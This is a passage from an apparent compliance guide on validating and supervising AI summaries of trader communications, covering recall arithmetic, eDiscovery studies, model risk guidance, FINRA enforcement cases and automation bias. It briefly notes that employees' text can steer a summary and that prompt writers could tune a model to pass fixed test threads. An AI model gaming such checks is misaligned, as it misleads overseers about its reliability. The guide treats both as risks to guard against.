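A plain random sample of unflagged messages is a slow way to find such gaps. The good detector described earlier catches 90 of the 100 bad messages in a million. The ten it misses are among nearly 999,000 unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. Random samples are still worth taking for more common matters, such as customer complaints that the word list doesn't catch.

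For rarer misconduct, a firm does better to sample where it expects trouble: desks with past cases, messages sent shortly before a profitable trade, threads that end with "call me", or messages that a second detection method flags but the first doesn't. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, used this approach because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. They sampled only those parts of the unretrieved set that they believed were rich in relevant documents. A firm can't extrapolate from such a sample to all its messages. It can use any misses it finds to set an upper limit on recall, but it can't tell how far below that limit recall is.

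### How losses multiply

An issue reaches a supervisor only if it survives every stage from capture to the analyst's decision. With hypothetical but plausible figures, the arithmetic for 1,000 true issues looks like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Issues remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The firm captures the message | 0.98 | 980 |
| Detection raises an alert | 0.80 | 784 |
| The summary retains the issue | 0.95 | 745 |
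| The analyst recognises it | 0.90 | 670 |

recall = 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.67

The firm misses a third of the issues even though each share is fairly high. In this example, 39 issues are lost in the summaries and 196 at detection, so a firm that spent its whole budget on perfecting its summaries would be addressing the smaller problem. Perfect summaries would raise the number of issues caught from 670 to about 706, while improving detection from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to about 754.

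Multiplying the shares works only if each one is measured on the issues that made it through the previous stage. The 0.90 must be the share of issues that analysts recognise when the summary includes them. If the firm measures recognition on all alerts that contain an issue, including those where the summary left it out, it counts the omissions twice. The calculation in the table also holds only if analysts never open the original. If they do, they will recover some of the 39.

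Together, the last two stages pass 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the issues that reach an alert. The summaries make surveillance worse if analysts reading the originals unaided would recognise more than that, but improve it if the analysts would recognise only 75%, even though the summaries omit some issues. A firm that demands perfect recall from its summaries without measuring its analysts is holding the summaries to a standard no human reviewer meets.

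### What people miss without a model

Nobody seems to have published the share of issues that surveillance analysts catch. The best evidence comes from lawsuits, where lawyers have to search large collections of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Researchers have checked the results of these searches for four decades.

Blair and Maron studied lawyers who used a search system holding just under 40,000 documents to defend a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and had assistants repeat the searches until they believed they had them. On average, they had 20%. About 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the results looked good, and the lawyers couldn't see what the searches had missed. To measure what was missing, Blair and Maron had the lawyers judge samples of unretrieved documents without telling them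 where the documents came from.

The lawyers failed at searching, not reading, because they had to guess which words people had used. Roitblat and colleagues recount that one side in the case wrote of "the unfortunate incident" where the other wrote of an "accident" or a "disaster". Surveillance word lists fail in the same way. Managers' impressions can also mislead, because a manager who sees only escalated cases, like those lawyers, does not see what was missed.

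Roitblat and colleagues tested reading by having two teams re-review documents that lawyers had already reviewed. The first team found 49% of the documents the lawyers had marked, the second found 54%, and together they found 72%. Two computer systems found 46% and 53%, about as many as each team found alone. These figures don't measure true recall, because the original lawyers were also wrong about some documents.

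Disagreement on this scale is normal. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects results on overlap, which is the number of documents two reviewers both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When a single expert judged the same documents twice, it was 0.60 to 0.81. Re-reading closed alerts will also produce disagreements, but there should be fewer, because "did he promise to cover the loss?" is a narrower question than whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit.

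We have known for some time that software can match this standard. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, found that two teams using technology-assisted review, in which software helps people sort the documents, got better results than reviewers reading a whole collection would have. The newer question is how well language models perform.

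The law firm Redgrave ran the most informative recent test, on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. A generative AI tool sorted the documents in one review, and 24 people using an older machine-learning tool sorted them in another. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Measured against his decisions, recall was 87.7% for the AI tool (95% interval 78% to 94%) and 64.4% for the human team (52% to 75%). Keeling, one of the study's authors, reports in *Results Are In*, published on the AI vendor's website, that the AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time and the human review 1,123. He also reports elusion rates of 1% and 3%, a gap of 2 percentage points, compared with about 23 for recall.

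Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. The human team's figure counted a document as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer then accepted it, while the AI tool's figure counted every document it flagged, without review. If the same reviewers have the final say in both, the AI tool's recall drops to 59.5%, slightly below the older tool's 64%. Without reviewers, the AI tool's recall is 88% and the older tool's is 97%, though reaching 97% required an amount of reading that Cormack and Grossman think most people would find disproportionate.

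The objection matters a good deal for summaries because a person makes the final decision at surveillance firms, so the figure to expect is the one measured after that decision. In Redgrave's data, reviewers rejected about a third of the relevant documents the AI had found, which lowered the share found from 88% to 60%. Some of those rejections were honest disagreements with a single expert. Still, a firm that measures only whether its summaries retained the issue could be far off in its estimate of how many issues it escalates.

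The study also shows how a quality check can overstate recall. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the human team sampled the documents it had set aside, in the standard way, and concluded that its recall was 100%. The check missed documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, because the system treated those decisions as correct and learned from them. A firm would make the same mistake in surveillance if it sampled the alerts its software suppressed but not the ones its analysts closed.

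Redgrave later showed the expert the AI tool's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant but the tool had flagged, and he changed his mind on ten. By that count, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron argues that nobody can tell whether he corrected real mistakes or was merely persuaded by the tool's reasoning, since no second expert checked. A firm therefore has good reason to keep the summary from its re-reader until she has recorded her own decision.

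Other tests support this, with some large exceptions. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the same AI tool on 1,600 documents from a real case. Its recall was 89%, measured against human reviewers' decisions. Its results were less consistent when it had to sort documents by specific issue, which is closer to what surveillance needs. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared people with GPT-5.4 at choosing which research papers deserve a full reading. Both found 82% to 83% of the eligible papers, but the study could count only papers that the original review had already advanced, so the true figures may be lower for both. By contrast, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined tests of older and sometimes very small models on similar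 work, and found that 46 of 54 runs missed more than half of the relevant papers.

In all of these studies, the models read the documents and answered yes or no. None tested people who decide from a model's summary, which is the case a surveillance firm cares about. The studies do show that unaided human reading is a modest standard. If a firm's own analysts recognise 65% of the issues in original messages, a summary process that passes on 85% would be a large improvement. Only a parallel run on the firm's own alerts can show whether either figure is right.

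### Claims of fewer false positives

Regulators and vendors publish very little on missed issues. When the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their software for detecting front-running, it reported how often they tested and which parts of the software they examined, but gave no detection rates. About half of the banks concentrated on calibrating parameters, such as the size of price move that raises an alert. Calibration wouldn't have revealed that the news feed was never switched on.

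Vendors mostly advertise how many false positives they remove. FF News reports that a tool from the vendor Smarsh, which suppresses low-risk messages before they reach the review queue, cuts false positives by up to 60%. That figure doesn't measure how many real issues the tool also suppresses. The number might be zero, since much of the material is spam and disclaimers, but a reader can't tell from the 60% figure.

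The detector that raises 1,000 false alerts and 90 true ones from a million messages containing 100 issues has a recall of 90%. If a filter removes 600 of the false alerts and 30 of the true ones, false positives fall by 60% and the share of alerts that are real rises from 8% to 13%. Analysts will probably like the new queue, but recall falls to 60%.

The firm in A-Team Insight's interviews that cut its alerts by 98% removed about 884,000. If one in 10,000 of those contained a true issue, the firm missed about 88 issues. To rule out a rate that high, it would need to review a random sample of about 30,000 removed alerts and find no true issues. A buyer should ask a vendor for the tool's recall, the share of true issues it catches, as well as its reduction in alerts. The buyer should also ask how many known issues the recall figure is based on, who judged them, and whether they include issues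 in messages the tool suppressed.

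## Approve the model and control it in use

Suppose a firm's tests show that its AI summaries keep nearly every critical fact in English chats but omit one in five critical facts when traders switch between English and Cantonese. The firm has to decide whether to use the model, on which desks, and what to do when the vendor changes it. Banks call this model risk management. Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or used for a purpose it wasn't tested for.

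### What binds a broker-dealer and what only guides it

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the standard reference on model risk management for fifteen years. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, so a policy that still cites SR 11-7 as current is out of date.

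SR 26-2 doesn't bind broker-dealers. It addresses banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and sets no enforceable standards even for them. The agencies that issued it can still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices. AI summaries might have been excluded anyway, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates.

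In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI. As of July 9, that request was still planned, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). All of this may affect a broker-dealer in a banking group indirectly, through its parent's policies.

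The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which a partnership of the US Treasury and the industry published in February 2026, covers users of generative AI outside banking. More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it, according to *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026). It adapts a general AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has 230 control objectives. It includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI, which should help small firms that can't work through all 230. The framework is voluntary, though Young warns that it could become a standard for judging firms.

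FINRA's binding rules require a firm to have a reasonable supervisory system (Rule 3110) and to test it (*3120. Supervisory Control System*). The firm must name one or more principals and identify them to FINRA. These principals must test whether the supervisory procedures are reasonably designed and amend them where the tests show a need. Their annual report to senior management must include those amendments. If the firm had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year, the report must also discuss that year's compliance efforts, including its supervisory efforts.

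FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes supervisory procedures from the control procedures that test them. For example, a supervisory procedure might require analysts to open the original of every alert about a promised return, and the control procedure might have compliance staff check 50 of those alerts each quarter against the access log. A firm needn't test every procedure every year. It can choose which to test based on risk, considering new activities, past deficiencies and topics that regulators have raised. A firm would have trouble explaining why it left AI summaries out of testing in their first year, because they are new at most firms and FINRA has given generative AI its own chapter.

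### Who does what

SR 26-2 is still the most useful description of method, and nothing stops a broker-dealer from borrowing it. Adapted to summaries, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record the tool | The manager who wants to use it | An inventory entry that states the permitted use |
| Rate its risk | Compliance or model risk staff | A rating, with reasons |
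| Set limits | The supervisory owner, before seeing any results | Written pass marks |
| Test it | Someone who didn't build, choose or tune it | A report that includes the failures |
| Approve it | The supervisory owner, advised by business and technology experts | Approval for named uses, desks and languages |
| Monitor it | Surveillance staff, with periodic checks by the tester | Regular results against the limits |
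| Re-approve it after a change | The tester and the supervisory owner | A new approval, or a return to the old version |

The permitted use needs precise wording, such as "summaries of English chat alerts, for Level 1 analysts who also have the thread open", so that the tester knows what to test. "Summarisation" alone would allow almost anything. The Federal Reserve points out that even a sound model can carry high risk if people misapply it. If a manager feeds the same summaries into a monthly digest, that is a new use and needs its own test.

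The inventory should also show which tools depend on the same model. If one model selects the alerts, summarises them and grades the summaries, a single weakness, such as not recognising a desk's slang, can cause all three controls to fail.

The Federal Reserve rates models by their purpose and by how much depends on their output, and it generally treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. Surveillance summaries therefore start with a high rating. A firm could reasonably lower the rating for a summary shown directly above a two-line message, because the analyst will almost certainly read the message too.

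Testers need expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. Data science skills aren't enough if the tester has never seen front-running, and an analyst whose bonus depends on launching the tool isn't independent. A small firm with nobody suitable can hire someone. The Federal Reserve gives more weight to how rigorous the review is than to the reviewer's place in the organization. It also keeps internal audit out of the testing so that audit can judge whether the process works.

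The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is finished, and that the bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. A surveillance firm could show the summary beside the original and require analysts to read both. This saves no time at first but produces data for the test.

### Why ordinary validation doesn't fit

A bank can check a credit model by waiting to see which borrowers default. Mondaq's memorandum explains that established ways of checking a model, such as comparing its past predictions with what happened, assume that the same input gives the same output and that a true answer exists, but neither assumption holds for a language model.

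Because the output varies from run to run, one good summary is weak evidence that the model is reliable. If a model omits a certain promise in one run out of ten, a tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance of seeing the omission at least once is 65% with ten runs and 96% with thirty.

The lack of a single correct summary is easier to deal with. Testers can check for the critical facts and ignore the wording, so two quite different summaries both pass if each mentions the promise. Testers still have to judge whether "he reassured her about the money" counts as mentioning it, so the written scoring rules should cover such cases.

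The firm's approval covers the prompts, the settings and the software that selects text for the model. The vendor may change any of these without notice and without changing the product's name or appearance. Prompts are included because small changes in wording can make summaries worse, as the medical and scientific studies described earlier found. The text under review is also part of the model's input, so what employees write can influence the summary.

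### An approval test with example limits

Neither SR 26-2 nor FINRA's rules and notices set numerical limits for a test like this. The Federal Reserve refers to performance thresholds but leaves the figures to each bank. The limits below are examples, and a firm should record why it chose its own.

| Test | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Share of threads whose summary keeps every critical fact | At least 97% |
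| The same test for each language, desk and type of misconduct | No more than one failure in 93 threads |
| Ten summaries of each thread | All ten keep every critical fact in at least 90% of threads |
| Issues that the summaries and analysts together miss | A 95% upper bound of 15% or less, and no more misses than analysts who read the originals |

The overall pass rate can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose a firm tests 900 English threads, of which 891 pass, and 100 threads in mixed English and Cantonese, of which 80 pass. The overall pass rate is 97.1%, which meets the first limit. The group test catches the problem, so the firm can approve the model for English alone and have analysts read the mixed threads.

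If the firm tests 93 threads and finds one failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. No failures in 59 threads or two in 124 would support the same claim. The firm has to choose the sample size before it starts, because adding threads until the result passes makes it more likely to approve a model with a true failure rate of 5% or more.

Testing every combination of groups would be far too much work. A firm with three languages, six desks and five types of misconduct has 90 combinations, which would take 8,370 threads. If each thread counts towards its language, its desk and its type of misconduct, a balanced set of 558 is enough. However, this smaller set could miss a weakness confined to one combination, such as Spanish complaints on the municipal bond desk. Ten summaries of one thread don't count as ten threads, since they all test the same promise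 in the same words.

The ceiling on missed issues applies to the upper bound because otherwise a small test would be the easiest way to pass. Analysts who miss 10 of 100 known issues have the same observed rate, 10%, as analysts who miss 20 of 200. But the upper bound is about 16% for the smaller test, which fails, and about 14% for the larger one, which passes.

Strict limits can also block an improvement. If analysts reading originals miss 35% of issues and the summary process misses 18%, the 15% ceiling would make the firm keep the worse method. A supervisory owner could still approve the summaries with a written reason, and the parallel run would be good evidence. She shouldn't loosen the limit afterwards and record an ordinary pass.

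### Monitoring, retesting and going back to manual review

The firm needs to log the model version, prompt version, settings and input text for every summary. If a re-reader finds a guarantee from May that the summary missed, the firm can find every other summary the same version produced and check those too.

A fixed set of test threads is the best way to catch unannounced model updates. Suppose a firm runs 100 such threads every week, and its approved model omits a critical fact in two of them on average. Chance alone would produce six or more omissions in roughly 1.5% of weeks, or a little under once a year, so six is a sensible point to stop and investigate. Whoever writes the prompts shouldn't see these threads, or they may tune the model to pass them.

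A fixed test set can't reveal a change in the traders' messages. A new product brings new slang, and a desk may hire people who write in another language. The Federal Reserve includes changes in products, activities and clients among the things to monitor. A firm can track the mix of languages and the length of threads, and add recent conversations to a second test set every quarter.

Override rates measure how often a person rejects what the summary implied, for instance when an analyst opens the thread and escalates an alert that the summary made look harmless. They are hard to interpret on their own, because a fall from 8% to 1% might mean that the summaries got better or that analysts stopped opening threads. Access logs can help tell the two apart.

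| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, or the firm changes the prompt or settings | Repeat the full approval test before using the new version |
| A new desk, language or product starts | Test that group, and have analysts read its originals meanwhile |
| Someone wants to use the summaries for another purpose | Start again from the inventory entry |
| The weekly check fails | Return to the last approved version or to manual review |
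| A re-reader finds a serious miss | Recheck similar alerts and find the cause |

Staff may not think of a changed setting as a change to the model. According to FINRA's (2025) disclosure record, Raymond James Financial Services and an affiliate settled a case with FINRA in 2024 after inadvertently applying a data filter that kept more than a million mutual fund purchases out of their automated surveillance. They found the filter during an unrelated review. Scheduled checks of a list of every active filter would depend less on chance.

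Manual review works as a fallback only if the firm has enough people to do it. In the earlier example of 5,500 alerts a day, a team sized for one-minute summaries would, without extra staff, have time to read the originals for only about a third of the alerts. A firm can plan for this by keeping the previous version available, training people in other departments as reserves, and deciding in advance which alerts to read first.

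Merrill Lynch had no adequate fallback when it changed its system for detecting money laundering. FINRA found that by 2011 the firm believed the system produced too many false positives and decided to change how it generated and scored alerts. During the change, from September 2011 to February 2012, the firm stopped investigating groups of alerts that came only from that system. It left 1,015 instances of potentially suspicious activity uninvestigated until 2014, after FINRA's inquiry had begun. The new scoring was also faulty because it counted repeated suspicious transfers involving high-risk parties only once. The firm paid $13 million over these and other failings, without admitting or denying the findings.

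### Tools from a vendor

A firm that buys its summarising tool usually can't inspect the model, but remains responsible for supervision. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021), which applies Rule 3110 to outsourcing, reminds firms that their supervisory systems and written procedures must cover work done by vendors and by the vendors' own suppliers. A surveillance vendor may well rent its language model from another company, so the firm has to ask about both companies.

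This notice, like the later one on generative AI, creates no new requirements. But the law firm Morgan Lewis (2021) expects that FINRA may want to see a documented process for choosing and supervising vendors.

Before signing, a firm should ask the vendor:

- which model the tool uses, who supplies it, and whether the firm can stay on one version
- how much notice the vendor gives of a change, and whether the old version stays available while the firm tests the new one
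- whether the firm can see the prompt and export the logs
- what happens to a thread that is too long for the model
- in which languages the vendor has tested the tool's accuracy
- whether anyone uses the firm's messages to train a model, and what happens to them when the contract ends

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA also describes firms that assess how their vendors use generative AI and keep an inventory of vendor software with version numbers. Some contracts forbid the vendor from putting sensitive firm or customer data into an open-source generative AI tool. Firms also review a product's default settings, which matters here because a default may limit summaries to three sentences or skip attachments.

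Vendors can refuse to disclose how their models work. The Federal Reserve accepts this but still expects banks to have vendor models validated, by their own staff or an outside party. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for summaries, because a tester needs only the threads and the summaries to count omissions. The firm must run that count on its own messages, because a vendor's results from other customers don't reflect the firm's desks, slang or missing feeds. A small firm may also lack the bargaining power to get notice of updates. It can still run the weekly check and restrict the tool to uses in which an analyst reads the original.

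A badly designed test of a vendor can cause the result it is meant to check. Goldman Sachs relied on a vendor to mail prospectuses, the documents that describe a fund, to first-time buyers of exchange-traded funds. About once a month, it emailed the vendor to confirm that prospectuses had been mailed for a small sample of the previous day's trades. The vendor misread those emails as orders to send the prospectuses, sent them, and confirmed delivery. FINRA found that, because of design flaws in the firm's own system, many customers got no prospectus, and nobody noticed for more than five years. The firm had a daily log of how many prospectuses were due but didn't compare it with the number mailed. FINRA fined the firm $700,000 and found, among other things, that it had failed to test its supervisory procedures adequately. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

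A surveillance firm would make a similar mistake if it sent its vendor a folder of test threads to summarize, because the vendor's staff could check or improve the summaries by hand. The firm should instead put the test threads through the ordinary queue without warning the vendor, and compare its own count of alerts with the vendor's count of summaries.

### Raymond James and the tuning of word lists

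In an earlier case, FINRA fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million over its review of email. According to FINRA's news release, flaws in the firm's system let millions of emails evade meaningful review over nine years. The word list wasn't reasonably designed to catch certain kinds of misconduct that the firm should have expected to recur, given its business and disciplinary history. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to a risk-based review of past emails.

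FINRA also found that the firm didn't periodically test how the system was configured or how well it worked. The firm's "primary focus" was reducing the number of false positives, when it should have been making sure the list caught the emails it needed to catch. The team that read flagged emails was too small, and the firm didn't add enough people as volume grew. The firm left some staff who serviced customer accounts out of the review altogether. It applied only part of the list to the emails of about 1,300 representatives in branches with their own email servers.

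Reducing false positives is a good aim, and FINRA didn't object to the aim itself, but a shorter queue can hide a fall in recall. Managers can make the same mistake with summaries. Suppose a manager changes the prompt to ask for two sentences instead of five, and average review time falls from 60 seconds to 40. At 5,500 alerts a day, the firm saves about 30 hours daily. If the shorter summaries keep the critical fact in 91% of problem threads, down from 97%, then six more of every hundred such threads have a summary that omits it. The closure rate also rises, because blander summaries give analysts less to worry about, so a manager who tracks only speed and closures will think the change has worked.

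A firm can guard against this by requiring the test for critical facts after every change, especially when the change is meant to save time. Some of the test cases should come from the firm's own disciplinary record. For example, if one of its representatives has borrowed money from customers, the firm should know how often its summaries mention a loan.

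## Decide what a supervisor must read in the original

Even a well-tested model will sometimes leave a guarantee out of a summary, and a person who signs off on that summary can catch the omission only if they have read the original. Having a person sign off on every summary is a common proposal, and FINRA wants something similar. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms should have accountable people who look at the results of processes that move to AI.

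### What a signature can catch

An analyst who doubts a fabricated line such as "The representative explained the risks" knows what to search the thread for. But if the summary leaves out a guarantee, she has no line to question and could find the guarantee only by reading the whole thread, which the summary was meant to spare her.

Someone who reads only the summary is not an independent check on it. Suppose 1,000 alerts each contain a true issue, and the summaries keep the issue in 950 of them. An analyst who recognises 90% of the issues she reads about escalates 855. If an equally good principal then reads the summaries of the alerts she closed, he finds about 85 more, for a total of 940. Adding more reviewers who read only the summaries could never raise the total above 950, because the summaries omit the other 50 issues. Even 940 is optimistic, since bland wording that misled the analyst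 will probably mislead the principal too.

Occasionally an analyst can tell that a summary has left something out. If the detection software flagged a message for "promise of return" and the summary mentions only a repayment date, an attentive analyst will wonder why it doesn't mention a promise. The screen should therefore always show the alert reason, copied from the detection software rather than rewritten by the model.

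Giving the reviewer the original helps, but reviewers may still miss many errors. In a 2025 experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the wrong statements, so people don't seem to share the AI graders' particular difficulty in catching omissions. Reviewing patient messages is quite different from reading a trader's chat, so these figures are only a rough warning.

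### How people treat wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the habit to how people divide their attention. On that account, an analyst with a full queue will tend to focus on whatever the machine hasn't already dealt with.

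The most relevant recent experiment is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

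Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The second group's averages include three cases with good advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

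*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers' share also fell, from 82% to 46%, so a firm can't solve the problem just by having principals sign off. The ten correct suggestions resemble the first few weeks with a new surveillance tool, when analysts learn that its summaries are usually fine.

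*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports more favourable results from a 2026 trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy got worse with AI in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations, partly because the AI was seldom wrong. It gave an incorrect prediction in 120 observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. If all 12 were among the 120, about a tenth of the AI's incorrect predictions led to harm by that definition.

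Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied both effects. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see an AI answer with citations, and then keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI answer, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

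The harm depended heavily on the citations. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. This is a problem for summaries that link back to the source, because a link that looks relevant may make an analyst trust a false claim more than she would without the link.

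### Whether compliance staff would do the same

Nobody appears to have run such a trial with surveillance analysts. The trials in medicine show how people tend to err, but a firm can't assume the same percentages apply to its analysts.

Some differences suggest that analysts would do worse than the physicians. The physicians had the whole case in front of them and could check the advice against it, while an analyst who reads only a summary can't. The trials also contained many errors, three in six cases or 12 in 40, which gave participants frequent reasons to become suspicious, whereas real misconduct is rare. In laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Similarly, an analyst who has opened 200 threads with harmless summaries and found nothing wrong may be less likely to open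 the next one.

Other differences should make the analyst harder to mislead than the physicians in Pakistan. A plain summary doesn't recommend an answer, so it probably sways the reader less than a proposed diagnosis does. Compliance work also trains people to suspect reassuring language, and they can lose their jobs over a missed fraud, whereas the physicians were working on fictional patients.

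*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the same holds in surveillance, analysts will rely most on summaries of forty-minute calls and three-week threads, where a summary saves the most time but can also omit the most.

### Criteria for reading the original

A firm needs written criteria for when an analyst must open the source record, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether something in the summary catches her attention. No FINRA rule contains a list like the one below. Some entries are based on a duty in the rules or on FINRA's guidance, and the others are judgements about what a reasonable system would include.

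| Situation | What someone should read | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A possible complaint, customer instruction, or movement of customer funds or securities | The whole exchange with the customer | Rule: the firm's review must identify these subjects. Reading the exchange is a judgement about how |
| A trade that may involve inside information or manipulation | Orders, executions and the trader's communications for the period | Rule: the firm must promptly investigate. The extent is a judgement |
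| A language the reviewer doesn't know well | The original, read by someone fluent and independent | FINRA guidance |
| A red flag, such as a private payment or a move to another channel | The thread, until the analyst can explain the flag | Judgement, under the duty to supervise reasonably |
| Possible serious or irreversible harm | The original on the same day, before money moves if possible | Judgement |
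| An incomplete file | The missing items | Judgement |
| Ambiguous or coded wording | The passage and earlier uses of the phrase, read by someone who knows the desk | Judgement |
| A product, desk or language outside the model's tests | The original, until the firm has tested that group | Judgement |
| A summary that conflicts with the alert reason or the trading data | Every record in the conflict | Judgement |
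| A person with recent serious concerns on file | The thread and the earlier alerts | Judgement |
| A decision that would clear someone of a serious allegation | Every record the decision relies on | Judgement |

These criteria can fail if the analyst relies on the summary to decide which originals to read. Suppose the analyst must read every complaint in the original, but the summary turns "You lied to me and I want my money back" into "a concern about performance". The analyst won't know there is a complaint to read. The triggers therefore have to come from outside the summary. The detection software can search the source text for complaints and instructions, the file log shows what's missing, and language detection can run on the original messages. The list of people with prior concerns should come from compliance records. For coded wording that no software recognises, the firm has to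 rely on random re-reading and on people who know the desk.

A summary can be enough to raise a serious suspicion, but an analyst shouldn't dismiss one based on a summary alone. The entry on clearing someone makes this distinction because a wrong escalation is easier to correct. If an analyst wrongly escalates an alert because of a summary, the second reviewer opens the file and corrects the mistake. If she wrongly clears a representative of borrowing from a customer, the inquiry ends, and the disposition may reassure whoever handles the next alert about him.

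The entry on prior concerns needs limits, because at a large firm half the people on a desk may have a minor mark on file. A firm might restrict it to serious findings from the last three years. FINRA's proposal would have firms weigh a similar factor, a history of problems, for retail communications. The proposal also lists whether a communication appears to be tailored to a specific person, as most private chats in an alert queue do.

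Even when a person reads the originals, the criteria for selecting them also have to suit the firm's business. Behavox's *Your System is Not Enough* (2020) describes a firm whose chief compliance officer reviewed email every week, alternating between 100 messages picked at random by the archive vendor and messages that matched a list of 24 terms. FINRA found that the firm hadn't considered its branches, representatives and business units when choosing the number of messages or the terms. FINRA itself discovered emails suggesting that a representative may have committed fraud. The firm paid $32,500 without admitting or denying the findings.

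### Where a summary may be enough

The safest use of AI summaries is to order the alert queue. If a bad summary puts an alert about a golf day ahead of one about a missing wire transfer, and someone later reads both, the error only causes a delay. But if the queue never empties, alerts at the bottom may never be read, which has the same effect as closing them. The firm should set a maximum age, after which an alert moves to the top regardless of its summary.

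A summary can also help an analyst navigate an original she's going to review. For a forty-minute call, a list of topics with times lets her begin with the four minutes about the customer's account. She may then decide, based on what she has heard, that the rest needs only a quick listen, but she shouldn't skip parts of the call just because the list doesn't mention them.

When 400 people receive the same email, one person can read one copy and close all 400, provided that a digital fingerprint of the text confirms the copies are identical. A model that groups emails by similarity might include a copy to which someone added "don't mention this to Karen," and that line could go unread.

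Closing alerts on summaries alone is the most ambitious of these uses, and the firm should limit it to low-risk classes defined in advance. Automated delivery notices from the firm's own mail system are a workable class because software can identify them by sender and template. A class such as "alerts whose summary looks harmless" is unworkable because it relies on the summary being right. For each class, the firm needs a measured limit on missed issues and needs to keep sampling alerts at random for as long as it closes them this way.

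### Three invented alerts

An outside research firm sends a weekly newsletter to 212 people at a broker-dealer. Its disclaimer reads "past performance does not guarantee future results", and the word list flags "guarantee", so the newsletter produces 212 alerts. The summary describes third-party market commentary with the flagged word in a disclaimer. One analyst reads one copy, the software confirms that the other 211 match it, and she closes all the alerts together. Nobody needs to read the other copies, because nobody at the firm wrote the text and the flagged sentence doesn't promise returns.

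A representative then forwards the newsletter to 40 retail customers and adds, "Page 3. This one can't lose." His copy no longer matches, so it drops out of the group and someone has to read it in full. His comment is a prohibited promise, and he sent it to enough customers for the message to count as a retail communication, which a principal should probably have approved first. A model summarising the email could easily leave out his comment, because the newsletter makes up 99% of the text.

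The next alert comes from a chat in which a representative writes "call my cell" to a customer. The summary reads, "The representative and the customer discussed scheduling a call." That's accurate, and an analyst could sign it in five seconds, but it omits the detection software's reason for the alert, "possible change of channel." The analyst should read the messages before and after it in the thread, the customer's other recent messages, and the phone log.

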